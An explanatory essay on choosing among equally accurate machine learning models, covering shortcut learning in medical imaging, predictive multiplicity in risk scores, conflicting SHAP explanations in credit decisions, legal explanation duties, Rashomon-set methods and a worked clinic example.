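The taxi model trained on shortest routes completed 99% of its rides when nothing forced it off course. A passenger on one of those rides has no reason to care that the model lacks a good map. Someone choosing a model for credit or medicine could likewise argue that a wrong explanation doesn't matter as long as the predictions are right.

The argument for selecting by accuracy alone is good when new cases resemble the test cases, nobody uses the model to decide what to change, and nobody is entitled to reasons for a decision. An insurer forecasting its costs is roughly in that position. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) describes a model of pneumonia deaths as good for health insurers but needing repair before anyone uses it to decide how to treat patients. The insurer only needs to predict what will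 happen to patients under the care they already receive.

But conditions can change without warning. Suppose the lender in the loan example approves everyone with a predicted risk below 10%. With the postcode model, 5.4% of the approved borrowers default, against 5% with the income model, so the lender loses little. Then suppose rising rents mix the districts until all four combinations of income and postcode are equally common, while the true risks stay the same. With the income model, 5% of the approved borrowers still default. With the postcode model, 15% do, the same rate as if the lender approved people at random. A test on the old records would not have revealed this difference.

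### A true pattern that was dangerous to act on

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

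A simpler system produced readable rules, including one that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, adds that other patients may not always get care so quickly.

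Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 patients have asthma. Six of them die with intensive care, but 25 would die if the hospital sent them home:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) = 0.06, \qquad P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}, \mathrm{do}(\text{send home})) = 0.25$$

A model that predicts a 6% risk for these patients matches the records exactly. If the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, all 100 asthma patients go home and 19 more of them die.

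Better data fidelity would not have prevented this, because an explanation that matched the data perfectly would still show that asthma patients are less likely to die. The hospital needed to know how likely they were to die if sent home, and it can't estimate that from the records if almost no asthma patients went home.

Selecting by accuracy would even favour the dangerous model. The asthma patients in the test data also received intensive care, so if a doctor corrects the prediction for asthma patients to 25%, the mean squared error on the test data rises by $0.19^2 = 0.036$ for those patients and by 0.0036 overall. The uncorrected model would look less accurate only after the hospital had started sending asthma patients home.

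The project team chose logistic regression over the neural networks for use on patients. The logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but the team could correct it by changing one weight. They also knew ways to correct the networks for asthma, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed, for example about pregnant women, who may also receive more intensive treatment.

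Later results support that worry. Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on 14,199 pneumonia patients from the same project and found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. They suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more intensive care, but had not confirmed it.

The case doesn't document any harm to patients, because the networks were never used on them, though it is often cited as a warning. The team also inferred that the networks had learned the asthma rule, but didn't demonstrate it. The cautious choice of logistic regression lowered AUC by 0.09 on the dataset with the largest gap between the models. Using a less accurate model could also lead a hospital to send home some patients who need to be admitted.

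### Models that recognise the hospital

In the asthma case, the pattern would have failed because the hospital acted on it. A pattern can also fail because the model moves to another hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They then tested the networks on X-rays from Indiana:

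| Training images | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Training on both sources hardly improved the model within either hospital, where its AUC was 0.733 on NIH images and 0.805 on Mount Sinai images. The large apparent improvement came from comparing images from one hospital with images from the other.

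About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. In the combined data, about 73% of the pairs used to calculate the AUC match a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia against an NIH image without it. A model can rank all of those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. If it guesses when both images come from the same hospital, its AUC is about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a rule that used only the hospital. The combined model's scores imply that it ranked nearly all of the 73% correctly.

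A network can easily learn to recognise which hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained one that did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images.

To test directly whether a difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, they also built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. With equal rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the original hospitals. With a tenfold difference, its score at the original hospitals rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. A developer who tested only on new images from the original hospitals would therefore have chosen the training set with unequal rates, which taught the model to use the hospital to predict pneumonia.

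In the main comparison, however, choosing by accuracy would not have picked the wrong model, because the combined model also had the highest AUC in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, though, too few to rank the three models reliably. The danger was that doctors would expect an AUC of 0.931 and get 0.815.

Similar shortcuts appeared during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the review *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, many chest X-ray models relied on the font of a hospital's labels, the presence of chest drains, or whether the patient was lying down. Patients too ill to stand are more likely to have severe disease, so a patient's position predicts the diagnosis without showing anything about the lungs.

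### Cancer tests that detect something else

More recent work shows the same problem in cancer diagnosis. Laboratories test tumours for mutations and other biomarkers that help doctors choose a treatment, and developers hope to predict the results from microscope images instead. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson et al., 2026) found that, in the data used to train these models, biomarkers depend strongly on one another and on other clinical features. The models therefore learn the combined effects of several features, and their accuracy for one biomarker varies with the status of others.

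For example, mutations in the gene BRAF often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a different abnormality in the tumour's DNA. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 of 150 tumours with MSI have the mutation, compared with 40 of 850 tumours without it. A model that detects MSI perfectly but uses no other information would have an AUC of 0.75 for the BRAF mutation. That overall score would hide the fact that the model's AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing, both among tumours with MSI and among those without it.

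According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, the study covered more than 8,000 patient samples from four types of cancer, and the models' accuracy fell substantially within subgroups such as tumours with MSI. For some tasks, the models scored just over 80%. A prediction based only on the tumour's grade, which pathologists already assess, scored about 75%, so much of the models' apparent success was possible without them.

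The objection that prediction is enough is partly right here. The researchers consider such models useful for deciding which patients to test first or for screening candidates in drug development. If a laboratory test follows, a model that detects MSI can still help find tumours with BRAF mutations. The model becomes dangerous when it replaces the test, because a patient with MSI but no mutation could receive the wrong drug. The study shows this risk but doesn't report patients who received the wrong treatment.

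### Equal accuracy, different decisions

In the cases so far, accurate models caused harm by failing under new conditions or by guiding an action. In credit and criminal justice, a person can have reason to complain even if the model performs exactly as its test suggested, because another equally accurate model would have led to a different decision.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives a simple example. Two yes-or-no traits divide 100 people into four equal groups, and the outcome is positive for people with exactly one of the traits. A linear rule can predict at most 75 of the outcomes correctly, and four different rules do so. Any two of these rules disagree about 50 people, and everyone's prediction depends on which rule the developer picks.

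Marx and colleagues then looked for such conflicts in eight US datasets on rearrest and failure to appear in court. They computed the linear model with the lowest training error, then considered every linear model whose error was at most one percentage point higher. They measured two things:

- *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction at least one of these models would change.
- *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that would change if the developer switched to a single one of these models.

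In the COMPAS data on rearrest for any crime, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Across the eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. It also differed by race in the COMPAS data on violent crime, where the predictions for 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants depended on the choice of model.

These models were equally accurate, but they weren't very accurate. The best one for rearrest was wrong about a third of the time. Accuracy limits discrepancy, because when two models make opposite yes-or-no predictions for someone, one of them must be wrong. The number of conflicts therefore can't exceed the two models' errors added together. If the best model has error rate $R$ and the other is worse by at most $\epsilon$,

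$$\text{discrepancy} \le 2R + \epsilon$$

With $R = 0.327$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the limit is 66%, far above the 17% that Marx and colleagues found. With an error rate of 5%, it would be 11%. Switching between two highly accurate models can therefore change only a small share of decisions, though it can still affect some people.

The 44% figure is also an upper estimate of what happens in practice, because Marx and colleagues searched separately for a good model that would change each person's prediction, and a developer might never train most of those models. When they instead fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties, as a developer might, ambiguity was 10% and discrepancy was 7%. These figures are too low as a measure of how much predictions could change across all good models, but they are a better guide to how much a developer's ordinary choices would change them.

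Some disagreements between models don't show up in yes-or-no decisions. In an example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), two models make the same decisions for everyone, but one gives one person a risk of 9.3% and the other gives them 40.0%. A lender that only accepts or rejects applicants could ignore this, but one that sets interest rates by risk would charge that person very different amounts depending on the model.

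Switching models may not cause harm overall. If a lender approves the same number of people with either model and the same share of them default, the switch helps as many applicants as it hurts. Ganesh and colleagues add that arbitrary differences between models can be useful. If every lender uses the same model, someone it wrongly rejects is rejected everywhere, while different models would give that person another chance.

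The complaint is stronger when one decision is final and the person can't try elsewhere, as in a bail hearing. Marx and colleagues argue that people whose predictions depend on the choice of model should have a say in that choice and be able to contest the result. But they used historical records and didn't follow anyone detained because of such a choice, so they showed a risk of harm but didn't document any actual harm.

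### Which reasons does a refused applicant get?

Two models can reject the same applicant for different reasons. In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) measured how often this happens in two credit datasets and one on car insurance claims. For each dataset, they formed two sets of good models. One contained 100 models that differed only in random seed. The other contained the best 36 of 1,224 models, which could also differ in type and settings.

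When the threshold was set to accept half the applicants, two models from the same set disagreed about 4.35–12.7% of decisions. The explanations disagreed much more. For 1,000 people in each dataset, Brunet and colleagues compared the three inputs with the largest SHAP values. They counted a disagreement if the two lists contained different inputs, or if an input raised the risk in one list and lowered it in the other. They counted a contradiction only if one of the top inputs changed direction. With values drawn from the data to fill in missing inputs, the average rates were:

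| Data | What differed between models | Top three disagreed | A top input changed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | Random seed | 51.1% | 2.3% |
| Credit cards | Type, settings and seed | 79.4% | 36.5% |
| Serious late payments | Random seed | 35.6% | 2.4% |
| Serious late payments | Type, settings and seed | 59.9% | 11.1% |
| Car insurance | Random seed | 43.4% | 0.2% |
| Car insurance | Type, settings and seed | 76.6% | 13.0% |

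The first measure is strict, because it counts two explanations as disagreeing even if they agree on the two most important inputs and only swap the third for the fourth. A change of direction is more serious, because a lender could tell an applicant that their existing credit lines counted against them when an equally good model would have counted those credit lines in their favour. These contradictions were rare when only the seed differed, but much more common when the developer could also choose another kind of model.

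A lender can't identify the affected applicants by looking for uncertain predictions. In the credit card and insurance data, how much the models' risk predictions for a person differed was almost unrelated to how much their reasons differed. In the late-payment data, the relation was weak to moderate. So even an applicant whom every model would refuse may receive reasons that depend on which model the lender uses.

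The reasons given for a decision can also change over time. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* that a lender can make the inconsistencies worse by regularly retraining its model. They trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the starting weights, to study how much the networks' explanations differ. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that even if the model stays the same, repeated runs of SHAP can give substantially different reasons for one decision.

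This matters most to applicants who act on the reasons. Suppose the lender uses the postcode model, refuses someone with a low income in a poor district, and names the district as the reason. The applicant pays to move to a better district and applies again, but the explanation was wrong, so the loan is as risky as before. If the lender has since switched to the income model, it refuses the applicant again. If it still uses the postcode model, it approves the loan and takes on the risk.

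### What the law asks for

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, US lenders must give refused applicants reasons that accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. Lenders have this duty even if their model is accurate.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets people ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that score creditworthiness. They can ask if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

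Both provisions concern how the lender reached its decision, not whether the factors cause people to default, so they require something close to model fidelity. Leaving aside any discrimination law that restricts the use of postcodes, a lender with the postcode model could accurately give the applicant's district as its reason. It would not have to add that, under an equally accurate model, the reason would have been income. The notice could be correct and still mislead the applicant about what makes a borrower risky.

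So the legal duty partly answers the objection that prediction is enough. A lender can't defend a false notice by pointing to its model's accuracy, because the notice has to describe the decision truthfully. But it can comply fully while using a model that misrepresents the data.

### Explanations that researchers report as findings

Researchers have less excuse for ignoring data fidelity, because they often study a model to learn about the world. Wang and colleagues found that 42.5% of the 181 business papers they reviewed treated explanations of a model as evidence about the data.

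The sample came from three lists of leading journals, the Web of Science index, and SSRN, a site for papers that may not have appeared in a journal yet. Of the papers, 94% used SHAP and 13% used LIME. Three-quarters interpreted the direction of a variable's effect, and 97.8% interpreted its strength. People coded each paper, a language model provided a second reading, and the team settled any differences.

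The rate in leading journals is 16.1% (nine of 56 papers), compared with 54% (68 of 125) among the other papers. Stricter reviewing or differences in the topics that leading journals publish could explain the gap.

Some of the typical claims are wrong even as descriptions of a model. One is that we should choose features with positive average SHAP values because they have positive effects on the outcome. But in a linear model, every feature's SHAP values average zero over the data, whatever the feature's effect.

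Other papers use explanations to recommend action. One that Wang and colleagues cite treats SHAP results as the drivers of hotel guests' satisfaction and bases advice to managers on them. Good predictions aren't enough here, because a manager who follows the advice is changing an input.

The review documents a widespread mistake in reasoning, but the 42.5% is not a rate of false findings, because an unjustified conclusion can still be true. In simulations, the explanations of accurate models were usually right about the main relations. Some of the coding also depends on how one reads an ambiguous sentence. For instance, a paper that ranks variables by importance "in predicting" an outcome may be describing only its model. Nobody has rerun the 77 papers' analyses to check how many of their conclusions hold, or traced how many managers followed the advice.

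### Do people notice a bad explanation?

Harm would be less likely if people could spot bad explanations. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, tested whether they can with 327 participants, 286 of whom gave usable answers. Each participant labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again with help from a classifier.

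One group of participants saw a classifier with 97% accuracy, another saw one with 76%, and a third saw one that was almost always wrong. Some participants saw no explanations. The others saw explanations that highlighted four words in each tweet, which were either the words that mattered most to the classifier (the faithful version) or random words.

| Accuracy | Explanation | Stated trust | Gave up a correct label for the classifier's wrong one |
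|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |

The last column shows that mistake as a share of the opportunities to make it. Random explanations lowered people's trust when the classifier was less accurate, but when it was highly accurate, people reported the same trust whether the highlighted words were meaningful or random. This suggests that high accuracy can make people less critical of an explanation.

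However, people followed the accurate classifier more often when its explanations were faithful, so they seem to have responded to the quality of the explanations without reporting it. They were also six times as likely to adopt its mistakes with a faithful explanation as with none. The classifier typically made only one mistake in 15 tweets, and each condition had only about 32 people, so the exact rates are uncertain. Papenmeier and colleagues call this measure of behaviour ambiguous and recommend further tests.

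In the experiment, the random words misrepresented the classifier, and everyone could read the tweet and judge whether the words seemed relevant. The experiment didn't test explanations that are faithful to an accurate model but wrong about the data, which are probably harder to notice. Even the practitioners Krishna and colleagues surveyed usually had no principled way to choose between two conflicting explanations, and most users see only one.

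Whether people notice such an error probably depends on what they already know. The asthma rule stood out because doctors know that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. Loan officers would find nothing strange in the claim that people in poor districts default more often, because it is true in their own records.

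## How should one choose among equally accurate models?

A loan officer can't tell from one explanation whether an equally accurate model would have produced a different explanation. An analyst can find out by training several equally accurate models and comparing their explanations. This is a sensible first step because it takes computing time but no new data.

### Agreement as a warning sign

Wang and colleagues tested whether such a comparison shows when to distrust an explanation. For each of their simulated datasets, they compared the feature rankings of ten similarly accurate models and averaged the correlations over all 45 pairs. They also measured how often two models predicted the same class. Across the datasets, these two kinds of agreement had the following correlations with alignment to the true process:

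| Explainer | What the models agree on | Correlation with strength alignment | Correlation with direction alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Rankings | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| SHAP | Predictions | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| LIME | Rankings | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| LIME | Predictions | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Agreement on SHAP rankings accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation in strength alignment but only about a tenth of the variation in direction alignment. The share is lower for direction partly because the rankings use the size of the SHAP values and ignore their sign. Two models can rank the features identically even if the outcome rises with a feature in one and falls with it in the other. An analyst who cares about direction should compare it directly, for example by checking whether the models' partial dependence plots rise and fall together.

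Low agreement isn't always serious. If two features have almost equal effects, small errors will swap their order in some models, which lowers both agreement and alignment even though every model is nearly right.

Agreement is informative when models make different mistakes. If two rankings each have a correlation of 0.9 with the truth and their errors are unrelated, their correlation with each other will be about 0.81. If each ranking's correlation with the truth is only 0.5, their correlation with each other will be about 0.25. But models can also share a mistake. Wang and colleagues' simulations hardly tested for shared mistakes, because the models received every feature that determined the outcome, and the test cases came from the same process as the training cases.

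Equally accurate models can all make the same mistake when a variable is missing. In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly and colleagues predicted loan default from FICO's credit data, adding one variable at a time. When the only input was the percentage of a person's credit accounts that carried a balance, every good model relied on it. After they added several other variables, some good models no longer relied on it. An analyst who had only the first variable would have found that all the good models agreed, and might have concluded that balances drive default.

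Models can also learn the same shortcut. If a hospital's X-rays carry a marker that predicts pneumonia, ten networks trained on them may all rely on the marker. So although disagreement between models is a warning, their agreement doesn't prove that any of their explanations is right, especially if the models are all of one type.

### Summarising the whole set

Ten models are a small sample of the Rashomon set. Model class reliance covers the whole set, but it gives only a variable's lowest and highest importance, and those limits can change a lot with the data sample. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, showed this by resampling 124 observations from a known rule 500 times. The number of good models ranged from ten to more than 10,000. In one resample, a variable's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, so some good models didn't rely on it. In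 another, its importance ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so every good model relied on it.

Their method allows for both problems, the many good models and the changing sample:

1. Resample the data many times, with replacement.
2. For each resample, find every model in the chosen class whose loss is within the margin.
3. Compute the variable's importance in each of these models.
4. For each possible level of importance, compute the share of models at or below it, then average the shares over the resamples.
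5. Use the resulting distribution to report the variable's average importance and how much it varies.

The averaging in step 4 gives every resample the same weight. Suppose one resample has 10 good models, 2 of which have an importance below 0.1, and another has 10,000 good models, 6,000 of which have an importance below 0.1. The shares are 20% and 60%, so the average is 40%. Pooling all the models would give about 60%, because nearly all of them come from the second resample.

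Donnelly and colleagues connect this distribution to the data-generating process by assuming that if the good models match the true process in their losses, they also match it in the importance of each variable. They defend the assumption for linear and additive models, among others. But it fails if one input is an exact copy of another, because models with identical losses can then rely entirely on either one. If the two inputs have a correlation of 0.99, the losses must match very closely before the importances do.

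Step 2 is also difficult for most types of model. Rudin and colleagues list algorithms that find all or most of the good models for small decision trees, additive models with few terms, and scoring systems that add up points. Analysts who use large neural networks can only sample the good models.

Many analysts already use automated software that trains many models and keeps the best one. *Quantifying Model Uncertainty with AutoML and Rashomon Partial Dependence Profiles* (2026) proposes keeping every model whose error or AUC is within 5% of the best, drawing a partial dependence plot for each, and averaging the curves into a Rashomon partial dependence profile. To show the uncertainty, the method resamples the models and computes an interval for the average curve.

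That interval shows how much the average depends on which models the software happened to train, not where the true curve lies. The paper tests how often the interval contains the best model's curve, which it did 71.6% of the time on average in 35 regression datasets. But this result mostly reflects the number of models that are good enough. If there are only two, the interval always runs from one curve to the other, so it must contain the best one. With more models, it shrinks around the average. Coverage was close to 100% for datasets with two or three good models, and 14% for a student performance dataset with 21.

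These methods can't allow for causes that nobody recorded. Donnelly and colleagues designed UNIVERSE, which enlarges the Rashomon set, to do this. The analyst has to supply an error threshold that allows for the missing variable, and a limit on how much a recorded variable's importance could differ between groups with different values of the missing one.

Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four real datasets with artificial labels. One of two decision trees produced each label, and the analyst couldn't see which. With all its adjustments, the method's ranges contained the true importance in at least 80% of trials, as intended. However, they supplied the correct threshold and limit, which nobody would know in practice.

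The method is perhaps most useful for finding how large a missing influence would have to be to overturn a conclusion. In the FICO data, every model close to the best accuracy of 71% relies on a risk score that lenders buy from outside agencies. Lowering the accuracy threshold to 68% lets in models that don't need the score. An analyst who thinks income or another missing variable could matter that much shouldn't call the score indispensable.

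### What averaging can fix

An analyst who doesn't know which model is right can average their explanations. Let $a_1, \dots, a_K$ be the importance of one variable according to $K$ models, $\bar a$ their average and $t$ the true value. Then

$$(\bar a - t)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k - t)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k - \bar a)^2$$

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the models minus their spread. For a low-income borrower in a poor district, the true contribution of income is 10 percentage points. The income model attributes 10 to it and the postcode model attributes 0, so their squared errors are 0 and 100. The average attribution is 5, and its squared error is 25, which is the models' average squared error of 50 minus their spread of 25. Averaging is therefore better than choosing one of the two models at random, but worse than choosing the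 right one. If all the models share the same error, the spread is zero and averaging does not reduce the error.

In all 18 simulated settings in *Quantifying Model Uncertainty with AutoML and Rashomon Partial Dependence Profiles*, the average partial dependence curve of similarly accurate models was closer to the true curve than the best model's curve was. The average curve's median distance from the true curve was 0.150 in regression and 0.042 in classification, compared with 0.218 and 0.052 for the best model's curve. The paper describes the benefit as especially large in noisy data, but the largest proportional gains in both tasks came at the lowest noise level. The simulated inputs also appear to be independent, so these tests leave out the correlations that cause much of the disagreement between models in real data.

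The evidence from Wang and colleagues on averaging over models is unclear. They write in their main text that averaging over ten models helps SHAP recover the direction of effects, but in their appendix that it significantly lowers direction alignment. They also report in the appendix that averaging improves strength alignment for LIME. In both places, they conclude that averaging doesn't remove the worst errors.

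Averaging does make explanations more consistent. Ley and colleagues tested this by combining neural networks into ensembles. On one credit dataset, when one network replaced another, the median chance that an applicant's five most important features and their signs stayed the same was about 50%. With ensembles of 20 networks, it rose to 95%. On a dataset about home equity loans, it took 12 networks to raise the chance from near zero to about 40%. The team reached the same level with only two trained networks by adding small random changes to their weights and including further models on a path between them. This would help a lender that retrains its model regularly, but the team measured only whether explanations agree, not whether they correctly explain default.

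A common objection to averaging explanations is that the average may not describe any actual model. Neither loan model splits the ten points equally between income and postcode, so a lender that uses the income model can't honestly give a refused applicant the average explanation. The lender can avoid this by basing its decisions on the models' average prediction. With the practical version of SHAP, the averaged model's attributions are exactly the average of its members' attributions. The average explanation would then describe the model used for the decision, but it would still be wrong about the postcode.

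### Are simple models a better choice?

Rudin argues that analysts often don't need complex models. When outcomes are noisy, many models perform about equally well, and some are usually simple enough to read directly. For the FICO data, Rudin and colleagues found a decision tree with seven leaves in about eight seconds. Its accuracy was about 72%, similar to that of boosted trees and an eight-layer neural network.

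Rudin also cites her team's work predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, where they found that complex methods were no more accurate than logistic regression. Power engineers could understand the regression, and their comments helped the team correct the data. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, reported in 2001 that a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Rudin limits her argument to noisy problems and accepts that complex networks are much better for images and language.

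Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It’s Just Not That Simple* (2022), questioned whether people understand simple models better. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. Each participant saw one readable model (a linear regression or a decision tree) and one random forest, with or without SHAP explanations. For each model, participants predicted its output for a student or a house and named its most important feature.

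Participants did about equally well with both kinds of model but found the readable ones more confusing. Those who saw a decision tree often named the feature at the top of the tree even when another mattered more. Bell and colleagues suggest that the extra information about the readable models overloaded participants.

The experiment is better evidence about brief use than about careful checking. Participants spent about ten minutes on the survey, and everyone, including those who saw the random forest without SHAP, received a summary of which features mattered most in the model. The researchers didn't ask anyone to find a mistake in a model, although finding mistakes is the main reason a hospital might want a readable one. The pneumonia team, for example, discovered the asthma pattern by reading rules.

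The study also shows that a simple model can match a complex one on one measure and lose on another. For house prices, the best complex model had an accuracy of 89% and the best readable one 88%. But the tax office could inspect only a quarter of the houses. Among the quarter that each model rated most likely to be expensive, 85% were expensive for the best complex model and 78% for the best readable one. So an analyst should measure accuracy on the decision the model will support before treating two models as equal. (The complex model in the user study was a different one, which also scored 78%.)

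Even a model that everyone understands can misrepresent the data. The logistic regression and the two-layer additive model of the FICO data are both easy to inspect, but people's use of their available credit matters in only one of them. An analyst can't tell which model is right about default just by reading them, though reading them helps if the analyst knows something that the data don't show.

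### Using knowledge from outside the data

An analyst can use such knowledge by requiring that a prediction rise or fall with a particular input. Given a list of all the good models, the analyst can simply keep those that meet the requirement. Rudin and colleagues point out that experts often notice what they want only after seeing a model they dislike. They describe TimberTrek, a tool for browsing sets of models such as the 1,365 best small decision trees for the COMPAS data. An expert who objects to one tree can look for another without asking anyone to retrain the model.

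The linear example with a correlation of 0.99 shows how much a sign constraint can do. The true coefficients are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, and with a tolerance of 0.02 the coefficient of $x_1$ ranges from 0 to 2. Suppose an expert knows that $x_2$ can't lower the outcome. If $b_1$ is greater than 1, a negative $b_2$ would offset the mistake, but the constraint forbids that. The best remaining choice is $b_2 = 0$, which gives

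$$(b_1 - 1)^2 \le 0.02 \quad\Rightarrow\quad b_1 \le 1.14$$

The range shrinks to between 0 and 1.14. The constraint rules out the model $2x_1 - x_2$, but not the model that predicts $x_2$ and ignores the real cause. An analyst who imposes a sign also can't report that sign as a finding, because no other result was possible.

When the constraint doesn't decide between the models, new data can, especially if the analyst collects cases where the models disagree. The two loan models differ only for the 2% of borrowers whose income and district don't match. To separate the models by two standard errors, the lender would need about 2,500 borrowers drawn at random. If it chose only from that 2%, with equal numbers of both kinds of mismatch, about 50 would be enough.

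A stress test does something similar for conditions that are new to the model. The lender could test both models in a city where rich and poor people live in the same districts, and a hospital could use images from another hospital. The test data must lack the correlation that the analyst suspects the model relies on. If the second hospital uses the same markers on its X-rays, the test won't expose a model that relies on them. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary tests can differ widely on stress tests, so the analyst should test the exact trained network that will be used.

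An experiment is the best evidence of what happens when someone changes an input. Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them. They cite a semiconductor study that used SHAP to work out how production settings affected quality, then tested the conclusions in real production. When an experiment isn't possible, Rudin prefers to compare people who are almost identical except for the input in question. This avoids relying on one model's explanation, but it can still mislead if the people differ in something nobody recorded.

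Analysts can also choose models by the quality of their explanations. When Ley and colleagues set the size of the random changes to their networks' weights, they chose the value that made explanations most consistent without lowering accuracy by more than one percentage point. The resulting ensembles were usually about as accurate as ordinary ones, and sometimes up to a point more accurate. Without the limit, the procedure could have chosen bad models. A model that makes the same prediction for everyone has perfectly consistent explanations, and larger changes to the weights sometimes kept making explanations more consistent while accuracy fell.

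Rewarding explanations that look right has a similar weakness. In the clothing experiment by Dembinsky and colleagues, penalising attributions outside the clothing made the explanations look better but hardly raised accuracy when the shortcuts were random. Explanation quality is therefore safer as a way to decide which models need further tests than as the final score.

### A worked selection

Suppose a group of clinics has trained three models to predict which patients will miss appointments, using four inputs: earlier missed appointments, weeks of waiting, distance from the clinic, and the code of the desk that took the booking. All the figures are invented.

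| | Boosted trees | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 2,000 ordinary test cases | 85.0% | 84.6% | 84.2% |
| Inputs, most important first | Earlier misses, desk code, waiting, distance | Earlier misses, waiting, distance, desk code | Earlier misses, distance, waiting, desk code |
| Accuracy on 500 cases from a new clinic | 77.0% | 83.4% | 82.6% |

**Purpose.** The managers want to know how many extra patients to book each day at the existing clinics, which patients at all the clinics to phone with a reminder, and whether free transport would reduce missed appointments. Booking extra patients requires only good predictions under familiar conditions. The reminders require a model that also predicts well at the new clinic. The transport decision depends on what would happen if travelling became easier, which none of the models estimates.

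**Margin of error.** Each accuracy on the ordinary test has a standard error of about 0.8 points, but comparing the models patient by patient is more precise. The trees and the regression make different predictions for 120 patients. The trees are correct for 64 of them and the regression for 56, a difference of 8. If the two models were equally good, this difference would have a standard error of about $\sqrt{120} \approx 11$. The trees and the network differ on 200 patients. The trees are correct for 108 of them and the network for 92, a difference of 16 with a standard error of about 14. The clinics have no good reason to prefer the trees on accuracy, so all three models stay in the comparison.

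The regression's and the network's rankings agree most closely, with a correlation of 0.8. The trees' ranking has a correlation of only 0.4 with the regression's and 0.2 with the network's, mainly because the trees rank the desk code second. When an analyst asks what the code means, the staff explain that one desk used to handle urgent cases, and those patients rarely missed an appointment. The new clinic assigns its codes differently, so the desk code is probably a shortcut.

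In the stress test at the new clinic, the trees and the regression disagree on 80 patients. The regression is correct for 56 of them and the trees for 24, and this difference of 32 is more than three standard errors. The regression and the network disagree on 40 patients. The regression is correct for 22 and the network for 18, a difference that chance could easily explain. The analyst could retrain the trees without the desk code, but would then have to repeat the tests.

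For booking extra patients at the existing clinics, any of the three models will do, as long as someone checks its accuracy regularly and whenever the desks change. For reminders, the clinics should choose the regression, because it does as well as the network on both tests and staff can check its coefficients.

The clinics should run an experiment to test whether offering transport reduces missed appointments. Suppose 30% of patients who live far away miss their appointments, and the managers would pay for transport if it reduced this to 25%. The clinics would need about 1,250 patients with the offer and 1,250 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction.

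To explain missed appointments, the analyst can report that earlier missed appointments ranked first in all three models, while warning that something unrecorded, such as irregular working hours, could have caused them. The analyst should not tell managers whether distance or waiting time is the bigger cause until the experiment is finished, because the regression and the network disagree about which matters more and neither model's ranking measures the effect of changing them.

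If the clinics used the model to refuse appointments to patients who had a right to know why, they could no longer withhold explanations. They would have to give the factors the regression actually used, without presenting them as the causes of missed appointments. If they couldn't give those factors accurately, they shouldn't let the model make the decision.
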